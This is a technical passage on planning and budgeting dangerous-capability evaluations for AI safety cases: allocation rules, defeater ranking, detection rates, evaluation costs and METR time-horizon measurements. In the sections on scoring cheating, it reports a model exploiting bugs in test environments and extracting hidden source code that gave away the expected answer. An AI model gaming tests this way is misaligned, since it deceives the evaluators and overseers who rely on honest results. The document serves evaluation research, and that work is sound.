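### Inputs that several capabilities share

Most developers test for more than one danger. Suppose a developer tests for five, each with its own set of attempts, and what the elicitation teams learn about scaffolds and token budgets applies to all of them. Reducing the variance of E then improves all five estimates.

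If the developer wants all five estimates to be accurate and minimises the sum of their variances, the teams' term becomes √(5 × 0.16 × 50,000) = 200. The term for each set of attempts stays at 30.4, so the teams should get 6.6 times as much as any one set, up from 2.9 times with a single capability. Their share of the whole budget falls to 57% because the budget now has to cover five sets of attempts.

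The case for spending on the shared input is stronger if the developer cares about total harm from all five, because an error in E does not cancel in the sum. If the five contribute equally, the teams should get about 75% of the budget and each of the five sets of attempts about 5%.

These figures are exaggerated if the knowledge doesn't transfer. A team that finds a better scaffold for hacking may learn little about how to draw out a model's knowledge of virology, in which case the developer needs specialists for each subject. The reasoning also changes when the developer only has to decide which of two models is safer. An error in E that raises both estimates by the same factor doesn't change their order, so reducing it would not help. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) studies comparisons in which all the options depend on the same estimated inputs, and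 gives a method for choosing at each step whether to collect more data or run more simulations.

### Ordering doubts about an argument

The square-root rule needs a variance for each input. A claim such as "executives will follow the shutdown procedure" has none, and a safety team usually investigates such doubts one after another. Barrett and colleagues propose an order for doing this. Defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument come first. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could make earlier work useless. The rest go in order of a score:

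score = (W₁ × probability + W₂ × impact)/(W₃ × effort)

Probability is the estimated chance that the defeater will prove justified. Impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if investigators refute the defeater. The team rates effort from 0 to 1 and sets each weight, W, beforehand.

Barrett and colleagues apply the score to the two doubts they had examined in their fragment of a cyber safety case, using invented inputs and setting all weights to 1.

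| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Executives ignore the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The doubt about detection comes first. Dividing by effort makes sense, but adding probability to impact is harder to justify. A third defeater with a probability of 0.9, an impact of zero and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5, so the team would start with it even though refuting it could not raise confidence.

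The obvious correction seems to be to multiply each doubt's impact, which is the gain from refuting it, by the probability of refuting it, which is 1 minus the probability in the table. Dividing by effort then gives an expected gain per unit of effort of 0.25 × 0.08/0.6 = 0.033 for the first doubt and 0.35 × 0.03/0.8 = 0.013 for the second. The order stays the same, and the useless third investigation scores zero.

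But this correction ignores the main reason Barrett and colleagues give for including probability, which is to uncover real flaws as early as possible. Finding a flaw is valuable even though it lowers confidence, because the developer can then repair the system or take it offline. If p is the probability, I the impact and L the value of discovering a real flaw, measured on the same scale as confidence, a sounder score would be

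(p × L + (1 − p) × I)/effort

When L is the same for every defeater and I is small, this is close to the original sum with a weight of L on probability. Adding is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the possible flaws would be about equally serious, but often they won't be. With L = 0.2 for both doubts, detection still comes first, at 0.28 against 0.18. If an ignored shutdown procedure would be three times as serious as slow detection, with L = 0.6, its score rises to 0.50 and the order reverses.

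The weights cause two further problems. In the published example, probability supplies 90% of the numerator for the first doubt and 96% for the second, so impact has little effect on the score. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend a sensitivity analysis. They also expect a team with few resources to give effort a higher weight, but this would not change the ranking, because W₃ divides every score by the same number. To make effort count for more, a team would have to raise it to a power or leave out any investigation it lacks the resources to do.

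The method treats defeaters as independent, but Barrett and colleagues list several ways they might not be. For instance, one test could resolve two defeaters, or confirming one could lead to a redesign that makes the other irrelevant. A team can handle the simplest of these cases by scoring each investigation instead of each defeater, and counting the benefits for every defeater the investigation addresses.

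### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Engineers who analyse nuclear plant risk rank components by importance. They calculate the plant's risk, change one component's failure probability, and calculate the risk again.

- Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed.
- Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component had already failed.
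- Birnbaum importance is the difference between the risk with the component failed and the risk with it working perfectly.

These measures help a plant operator choose which parts to maintain most carefully. They are less useful for deciding what to measure, because none of them depends on how well anyone knows the failure probability. In the running example, harm would fall to zero if any one of the four inputs were zero, so A, q, E and H all have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%.

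Suppose refusals let 20% of attacks through and monitoring misses half of those, so 10% succeed. Harm would rise fivefold if refusals stopped working but only double if monitoring did, so refusals deserve more protection against failure. But the developer may have estimated the refusal rate from thousands of tests, with a spread of 0.05, and monitoring's miss rate from only a few incidents, with a spread of 0.25. Monitoring then contributes 25 times as much variance to the estimate of harm, which makes it the better choice for further measurement.

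Fussell-Vesely importance is more informative when the total harm is a sum over separate routes. It then equals each route's share of the harm, which is also the sensitivity of log R to that route. Multiplying this share by the route's spread gives the route's approximate contribution to the spread of R. A route that accounts for 70% of the harm with a spread of 0.2 contributes 0.14, while one that accounts for 30% with a spread of 0.6 contributes 0.18, so the smaller route would be the better one to study.

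All such rankings are less stable when they involve attackers than when they involve valves and pumps. Strengthening one pump doesn't make the one beside it fail more often, but criminals who find one route blocked will try another.

### Tests at different levels of danger

Evaluators also have to divide a capability budget across levels of severity, from skills that today's models nearly have to those that would cause a catastrophe. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this choice in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests at each level a detection rate r, which represents how well those tests detect that a model has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. They assume there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

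If a model has reached level y and the threshold is at y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

For a constant rate r, the chance of a miss is exp(−r(y − y*)), which shrinks as more testing is done between the threshold y* and the model's true level y.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become one level more dangerous each period. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. In the second half of the illustration, both rates fall to 0.1 above level 6, as they might if evaluators could not afford to build harder tests. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report.

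| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Below 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 periods |

The average lag in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out the many crossings that nobody detects.

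The two middle rows miss the crossing about equally often, even though one has far better tests below level 6. Only testing above the threshold helps detect the crossing, and the two sets have almost the same total there, 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the weaker but complete set and 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 for the other. If a given detection rate costs the same at every level, the weaker set costs 5 units over the whole scale and the other costs 12.4. The more expensive set does detect the crossing sooner when it detects it at all, and its estimates are more accurate before that point. With a constant detection rate r, the estimate settles about 1/r levels below the true level, which is half a level for the better tests and two levels for the weaker ones.

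Evaluators who put nearly all their money into severe tests cannot see danger rising towards the threshold, and may conclude from the lack of warnings that they have plenty of time. Harm could also occur below the threshold if it is too high. Evaluators who test only near the current frontier fall further behind as models improve, because each new forecast starts from an estimate that was already too low. Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to divide a fixed budget in each period between severe tests and tests near the estimated frontier, but they don't give a ratio. They add that starting late costs more, since evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

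The advice is more reliable than the percentages, which Bova and colleagues chose for illustration. They considered applying their model to real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but found it hard to infer detection rates from the results. Evaluators report the percentage of tasks an AI model passed or the percentage of responses that showed deception. These figures don't measure how likely the tests would be to catch an AI model that had reached a particular level of danger.

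The exponential formula also assumes that each further test is an independent chance of detection. If there were a 5% chance that poor elicitation would make the model fail every severe test, the chance of a miss would stay at or above 5% no matter how many tests the evaluators added.

### Dropping the hardest tasks

Harder tasks usually take a model longer, so they cost more to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's data to estimate that doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it. In a suite with equal numbers of tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the 64-hour tasks would account for about half the cost, and the 32- and 64-hour tasks together for about three quarters. An evaluator who needs to save money quickly will be tempted to cut the longest tasks first.

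Bova simulated how a tight budget affects capability evaluations. The simulated evaluators want to detect when a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person roughly two weeks. A full evaluation includes tasks that the model has anywhere from a 10% to a 90% chance of completing. When money is short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

The result depends on how evaluators turn the outcomes into a measure of ability. A weighted score, in which harder tasks count for more, worked only with close to the full budget. With less, evaluators detected the threshold crossing late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely they were to miss it entirely. This can happen because dropping tasks lowers the highest possible score. If five levels of task are worth 1 to 5 points and the threshold is 12, a model that passes everything scores 15, but without the fifth level no model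 can score more than 10 or cross the threshold.

The alternative is to fit a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and use it to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. In the simulation, this caused no extra lag, even with large budget cuts, because the curve extends beyond the remaining tasks.

That finding may be too favourable to the curve. The simulated models' success rates follow a logistic curve with a fixed slope, the shape the method assumes, but Bova found that the slopes in the real data varied considerably. A real model might do well on eight-hour tasks and then fail on two-week ones for a reason that shorter tasks don't reveal, or it might do better than the curve predicts. Evaluators could check for this by keeping even a few of the hardest tasks.

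The simulation also assumes that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If prices stay constant and cost rises in proportion to task length, the hardest tasks an evaluation needs would cost about 3.3 times as much each year under the simulation's assumption and about 17 times as much under METR's estimate.

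### The rising price of an attempt

The $100 attempt in the running example is moderately priced. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. PaperBench, in which a model tries to replicate machine-learning research, costs about $9,500 for 20 papers, or $475 per paper. Running each leaderboard test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

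Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, analyzed prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and did more reasoning. Evaluators of frontier models have to pay the rising price.

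If the price of an attempt rose from $100 to $1,000, the square-root rule would raise the share of the $300,000 spent on attempts from 25% to 52%. That share would buy only about 155 attempts instead of 760, and the spread of R would rise from 0.62 to about 0.67. Cutting the token limit would make attempts cheaper, but it would bring back the bias that AISI found at modest limits.

A higher price doesn't guarantee a better measurement either. Hugging Face describes a test of web browsing in which one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. In a different comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the configuration. Trying several scaffolds before the main test could therefore save more money than it costs.

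One reason to pay for expensive tests now is that a given capability gets cheaper over time. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, expects that thoroughly evaluating new capabilities will cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, but that many people will soon be able to afford to use them. He estimates that the price of a capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues find a smaller decline than earlier work, partly because they measure the price of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token, which accounts for newer models using more tokens. Even by their figures, an attack that costs $1,000 in computation this year would cost $100 to $200 next year.

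#### Cheaper ways to test

Evaluators can sometimes run far fewer tests and still rank models in nearly the same order. Hugging Face reports cutting computation by a factor of 100 to 200 this way on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. For agents, which work through many steps, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. A correct ranking may not be enough for a safety case, which usually depends on whether one model is above or below a threshold, because a small subset of tasks could rank ten models correctly and still misstate every success rate.

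*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to save money by testing only some models. The method estimates how the best achievable score changes with training computation, and it selects the models that would most reduce the average uncertainty in that curve. About 20% of the full budget gave nearly the same curve as testing every model, and 5% was enough for two benchmarks. A regulator following a trend could use this approach, but a developer assessing one new model has to test that model.

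Evaluators can also adjust the plan as results come in. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs more trials to scenarios that seem likely to produce serious failures, such as those with payments or irreversible actions. With 6% of the trials in its collection, it found 86% of what a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, and 3.5 times as much as an equal division of the same number of trials. This method is good for finding defeaters but poor for estimating q, because the scenarios it concentrates on produce serious failures more often than the rest, and a simple average would overstate the success rate. According to the paper, a scenario with few trials should be treated as unexamined rather than safe.

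### Published budgets

No evaluator appears to have published a budget that divides money this way between capability tests, elicitation and the other inputs to a safety case. The proposals by Bova, Barrett and their colleagues rely on simulations or invented figures, and the adaptive method divides trials only within a test. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish what their benchmarks cost to run, which would supply one of the two figures the square-root rule requires for each input.

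The other figure, the variance left after one unit of work, is harder to obtain for elicitation because several teams must test the same model independently. Even four teams would give only a rough estimate, since a spread calculated from four results is uncertain by about 42%. An error of that size would not ruin the plan. If the true spread between teams were 42% lower or higher than the 0.4 assumed here, attempts should get between 19% and 37% of the budget instead of 25%.

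## Dividing effort within one capability test

A developer with a fixed budget for a capability test has to divide it between building more tasks and running the model more times on each task. The best balance depends on what each costs and on how much the model's results vary. Several methods published in 2026 also assign more attempts to the tasks with the least predictable results. These methods can make a score noticeably more precise for the same money, but they don't reduce errors in scoring, modelling or elicitation, which can be much larger. The extra precision is most useful for comparing models, because some of those larger errors cancel in a comparison.

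### More tasks or more attempts

A test score can be wrong because the test happened to contain unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its attempts at them. Suppose a developer draws m tasks at random from all those it might have built and runs k attempts at each. The variance of the average score is

V = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate, and σ_w² is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. More attempts per task shrink only σ_w²/(mk), while more tasks shrink both terms.

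If a new task costs T and an attempt costs c, a budget M pays for M/(T + kc) tasks. Substituting this for m gives

V = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)(T + kc)/M

Two of the terms in this product depend on k: σ_b²ck, which rises with k, and σ_w²T/k, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of attempts per task is

k = √(Tσ_w²/(cσ_b²))

This is the square-root rule from the previous section, applied to tasks and attempts. The budget M doesn't appear in it, so a developer with twice the money should build twice as many tasks and keep the same number of attempts at each.

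Suppose a new task costs $2,000 in expert time and an attempt costs $20. Suppose also that the model succeeds 30% of the time, so a single attempt has a variance of 0.21, of which 0.09 is between tasks and 0.12 is within them. The best k is √(100 × 0.12/0.09), or about 11.5, so the developer should run 11 or 12 attempts at each task. The next table shows what $100,000 would buy.

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error of the score, in points |
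|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 47 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 44 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 38 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 6.0 |

Anything from 5 to 30 attempts is nearly as good as 12, so the developer needs only a rough idea of the variances. If the variances were 0.03 between tasks and 0.18 within them, the best number of attempts would be about 24, but running 12 would raise the standard error by only 4%.

METR (2026) typically runs eight attempts at each of the roughly 230 tasks in its software suite. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a coauthor of METR's original paper on these tasks wrote that the team had made as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars.

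#### When the tasks already exist

If the developer can take tasks from an existing benchmark, T is zero and the formula gives the lowest possible k, which in practice is one attempt per task. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks reduces σ_b²/m and leaves σ_w²/(mk) unchanged, because that term depends only on the total number of attempts. With $10,000, the developer can run 500 attempts. One attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 4.5 points for ten attempts at each of 50 tasks.

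Once the model has attempted every task, the developer can repeat the same prompts or reword them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares these options on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its plan used all 200 available questions first, then added new wordings of the prompt instead of exact repeats. Moving model calls to new questions and wordings roughly halved the error.

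Repeating tasks can be useful even when new ones are free, if the developer wants to measure something other than an average score. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. Part of the noise in its measure shrinks with the square of the number of repeats, so a few repeats per item can reduce the error more than the same number of new items. The best number of items is higher when items differ more and lower when this noise is larger.

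#### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Ten attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks, because a hard task tends to defeat all ten. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, which equals σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). With the variances above, ρ is 0.43 and ten attempts per task give a design effect of 4.9. Five hundred attempts spread over 50 tasks therefore give the same precision as about 103 independent attempts.

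The same formula applies to tasks that share a source, such as several bugs from one software repository. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to predict how precise a planned evaluation will be. For a typical submission to SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark described earlier, the predictions were usually within a few percent when the plan covered at least two repositories. Public results from a handful of other submissions were enough to plan the evaluation. A developer could likewise plan a test from its older models' results, though the plan might be wrong for a model with unusual strengths.

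The running example treats its 230 attempts as independent, which gives q a spread of 0.2. If they were instead ten attempts at each of 23 tasks, with a ρ of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 82 independent attempts. The spread of q would rise to 0.33, and the spread of R would rise from 0.735 to 0.78. Another 690 attempts at the same 23 tasks would raise the effective number only from 82 to 105, so the developer would need new tasks to make q much more precise.

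### More attempts where results vary more

Running the same number of attempts at every task is wasteful if the model nearly always fails some of them and succeeds about half the time at others. A few attempts are enough to show that a task is almost impossible, but a success rate near 50% takes many to estimate well. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for surveys that also applies here. If group h contains N_h tasks and a single attempt has a standard deviation of σ_h, the number of attempts in that group should satisfy

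n_h is proportional to N_h × σ_h

For a task with success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. If attempts cost more in some groups than in others, the developer divides each group's share by the square root of its cost per attempt.

Suppose a test has 80 hard tasks, which the model solves 1% of the time, and 20 easier ones, which it solves 40% of the time. The developer can run 1,000 attempts. An even split gives each task ten attempts and results in a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Neyman's rule gives each hard task about 5.6 attempts and each easier one about 28, which lowers the standard error to 0.56 points. An even split would need about 1,770 attempts to reach the same standard error.

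That improvement applies to the average score on these 100 tasks. In a safety case, the tasks usually represent a wider class of attacks, so the error also includes variance between tasks, which Neyman's rule does not reduce. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from that class, the total standard error falls only from 1.73 points to 1.66.

#### What can go wrong with a pilot

The rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows before the test. In its two-step form, testers run a small pilot, estimate σ for each group or task, and allocate the remaining attempts as if those estimates were exact. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time and gets five pilot attempts. There is a 59% chance that it fails all five, in which case the estimated σ is zero and the task gets almost no further attempts.

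*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) measured the damage on a set of online comments. The task was to estimate a text classifier's error rate from a limited number of human labels, with the comments divided into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The next table gives each method's squared error divided by that of an ideal allocation that uses the true standard deviations.

| Labels | Even split | Two-step rule | TS-Neyman |
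|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.3 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.7 | 1.08 |

The two-step rule was worse than an even split at every budget, and its disadvantage grew because a group that looked uniform in the pilot never got the labels to correct that impression. TS-Neyman, their own method, keeps revising its view. Before each label, it draws a plausible standard deviation for every group from the evidence so far, then takes the next comment from the group where one more label would reduce the error most. Groups with little evidence sometimes draw a high value, so they continue to get labels. (The figure of 0.90 reflects chance in the simulation.)

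In a separate simulation with continuous outcomes, increasing the pilot from two observations per group to five or ten removed nearly all the harm from a similar rule that also treated its estimates as exact. A pilot of ten would be too small for a dangerous capability with a 2% success rate, because 82% of such pilots would contain no successes.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, reached a similar conclusion for experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the sample between the two groups can give a less precise estimate than an even split. This can happen if the groups vary about equally, since an uneven split then offers little gain, or if the outcomes include rare extreme values. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss of precision to trusting a small sample's estimate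 of variance, not to large variance in the population itself.

A statistically correct allocation can still be unsuitable for a safety case. The hardest hacking tasks may get few observations because the model has failed all of them and the results look uniform, but a single success on one could overturn an inability argument. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of observations for every group.

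#### Learning from other tasks and other models

Testers can avoid estimates of zero by combining evidence across tasks. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and uses it to adjust the estimate for each task. Suppose the estimated average rate across the other tasks is 10%, and the model gives this evidence as much weight as ten attempts. A task with five failures in five attempts then has an estimated rate of 6.7% and an estimated σ of 0.25. Testers would give it about half as many further attempts as a task with a 50% success rate, instead of almost none.

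Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, tested this approach on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. With an average of 8 to 64 attempts per task, it reduced variance by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with an even split. A two-step rule without sharing between tasks reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though Shen and colleagues chose the rule's settings with knowledge of the results. Dividing attempts using the exact success rates would have reduced it by about 60%. Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time. Shen and colleagues shortened the delay by starting likely follow-up attempts early, but found no clear overall benefit at 8 attempts per task. From 16 attempts upwards, their method reached the same precision faster than an even split.

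Hierarchical models can also help evaluators analyse results they already have. In May 2025, AISI introduced HiBayES in its *Science of Evaluations* series, a statistical framework for evaluations whose results are nested, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. A hierarchical model uses results from other subjects to help estimate performance on a subject with only a few tasks, but the estimate may be poor if that subject is unlike the others.

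A cheaper model can also provide information for active testing, which chooses which questions to grade by predicting which answers will be most informative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much those answers varied in meaning, then graded a larger share of the larger model's answers in the groups with more variation. This lowered the squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection, or the standard error by up to 15%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 answers chosen this way were as informative about GPT-5.4 as 30 chosen at random. Across four benchmarks, the method needed an average of 22.9% fewer graded answers.

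Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated σ, which can't exceed 0.5. This limits the effect of a bad prediction, because a question in the least certain group is at most 1.7 times as likely to be graded as one in the most certain group. The method needs answers that testers can check automatically against a known solution, and a cheaper model that has trouble with the same kinds of questions as the model being tested. A small model that fails every hacking task in the same way would be a poor guide to a large model that solves some of them.

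In the running example, reducing the variance of q by 33.6% would only lower the spread of R from 0.735 to 0.726.

#### Paying to know how precise the score is

The allocation of runs that gives the most accurate score may not show how accurate that score is. Suppose a benchmark has 880 tasks and the developer plans five runs of each. If all five runs of a task always agreed, one run per task would give the same score as all five, but the developer could not tell from that one run that the others would agree.

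Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, therefore use some of their runs to repeat tasks. With 1,100 runs, they run each of the 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. They use the number of repeated tasks whose two runs disagree to calculate a 95% interval. The interval contains the average of all 4,400 planned runs at least 95% of the time, whatever the pattern of results. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was narrower than the interval from 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats made the intervals wider than those from randomly chosen runs in all 16 configurations.

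The method did much worse on agents, which are closer to the systems in a cyber safety case. The same kind of interval was wider than the one from random choice in 138 of 144 comparisons. The method depends on repeated runs mostly agreeing, so evaluators should check for that agreement in earlier results before using it. The guarantee covers only the planned runs on the chosen tasks, and Cheng and colleagues caution against treating efficiency estimates as safety guarantees.

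### Errors that better allocation doesn't reduce

These methods all reduce random error but not bias. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that the wording of a question, the settings and the context can all shift a model's results systematically. Testers can average over several wordings, but most benchmarks word each question only one way.

METR's measurements of time horizon show how large such shifts can be. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours, then fits a curve

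p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11 hours. One of the main authors of the method, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

#### How to score cheating

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

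METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours and a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three results robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

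How to score cheating depends on the claim in the safety case. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the programming, but it may have shown some of the skills an attacker needs. A developer could therefore count the same attempt as a failure in a test of research ability and as a warning in a test of hacking ability.

#### How to fit the curve

In a March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR examined several other choices. One was a mistake in the fitting procedure, a term that made the curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The next table compares the effects of these choices with sampling error.

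| Source of the difference | Model | Horizon as a multiple of the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 95% interval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 to 3.5 |
| Leaving out cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 |
| Counting cheating as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 23 |
| Correcting the fitting mistake | Recent models | As low as 0.8 |
| Using other reasonable curves | Recent models | As low as 0.65 |
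| Using only private tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Leading models | About 0.7, possibly 0.4 to 1 |

The two alternative treatments of cheating give estimates well outside the sampling interval, so that interval understates the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol. The modelling changes shift estimates by less than the sampling error, and METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its intervals. But most of these changes lower the estimate, so their effects can add up. Using only private tasks and allowing for errors in task lengths reduces the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

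Better results on short tasks can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

Adding tasks does reduce the sampling error. In January METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest, so the difficulty of those tasks is still uncertain even with a narrower interval.

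### When errors cancel in a comparison

A developer may want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. If it tests both models on the same tasks, it can compare them task by task, and differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

Suppose the old model scores 30% and the new one 38%, after each makes 12 attempts at each of 44 tasks. Each model has a variance of 0.09 between tasks and 0.12 within them, as before, and their true success rates on the tasks have a correlation of 0.9. If the models were tested on two separate sets of tasks, the difference of 8 points would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be luck. If they were tested on the same tasks, the standard error would be 2.9 points, so the new model would very probably be better at tasks of this kind.

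With most of the variance between tasks gone, luck within tasks accounts for more of the remaining error. The formula for k therefore gives a higher best number of attempts per model at each task, about 26 instead of 11 or 12.

METR calculates each model's interval separately, although the models mostly attempt the same tasks. Its data may therefore distinguish two models even if their intervals overlap. Resampling the same tasks for both models would probably give a narrower interval for the difference between them.

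#### Cancelling the elicitation factor

Elicitation errors can cancel in the same way. In the running example, suppose the old model succeeds at 2% of its attempts and the new one at 3%. If A, E and H are the same for both models, they cancel, and the new model's yearly harm is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 times the old one's.

With 230 independent attempts per model, the ratio has a spread of 0.26 and a two-in-three range from 0.8 to 2.7. With 2,300 attempts per model, the spread falls to 0.08 and the range narrows to 1.2 to 1.8. A test ten times larger therefore helps a lot in deciding which model is worse, but it would barely narrow the estimate of yearly harm.

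If the old model has been public for a year without causing serious harm, the developer might argue in a safety case that a new model with nearly the same abilities would add little risk. The argument assumes that attackers will behave as they did before and that the lack of serious harm wasn't luck. It also depends on how similar the two values of E are. The next table assumes a spread of 0.5 for each value.

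| Correlation between the errors in E | Spread of the ratio, 230 attempts each | Spread of the ratio, 2,300 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, elicitation accounts for most of the uncertainty once the developer has run 2,300 attempts. At correlations below 0.5, elicitation adds more uncertainty to the ratio than to either model's harm on its own.

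#### When the errors don't cancel

Newer models may gain more from better elicitation, as AISI found when it raised token limits. Suppose two models both succeed at 2% of attempts with a simple scaffold, but attackers can reach 3% with the old model and 6% with the new one. More attempts with the simple scaffold would make the developer more confident, wrongly, that the models are equally dangerous.

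The mix of tasks can also favour one model. Removing METR's public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of the effect came from a handful of AI research tasks, including one at which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never did. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Scoring rules also affect models unevenly, since a model that cheats more loses more when testers count cheating as failure.

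Trends depend on the same cancellation. If testers always measure half of a model's true horizon, every point on the trend is too low but the doubling time is right. Suppose instead that measured horizons grow eightfold in a year, doubling every four months, while true horizons go from 1.5 times the measured ones to 3 times. True horizons then grow sixteenfold, doubling every three months. METR's fitting mistake had the opposite effect: it made growth look too fast because it inflated recent models' horizons most. If correcting it lowered the last point by 20% and left the first unchanged, the eightfold growth would become 6.4-fold and the doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.5.

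To check whether errors cancel, the developer can test the old model again with the new model's scaffold and token budget. If both success rates rise by the same factor, the original comparison still holds. If one rises from 2% to 3% and the other from 2% to 6%, the developer has found a difference that no number of attempts on the original test would have shown.
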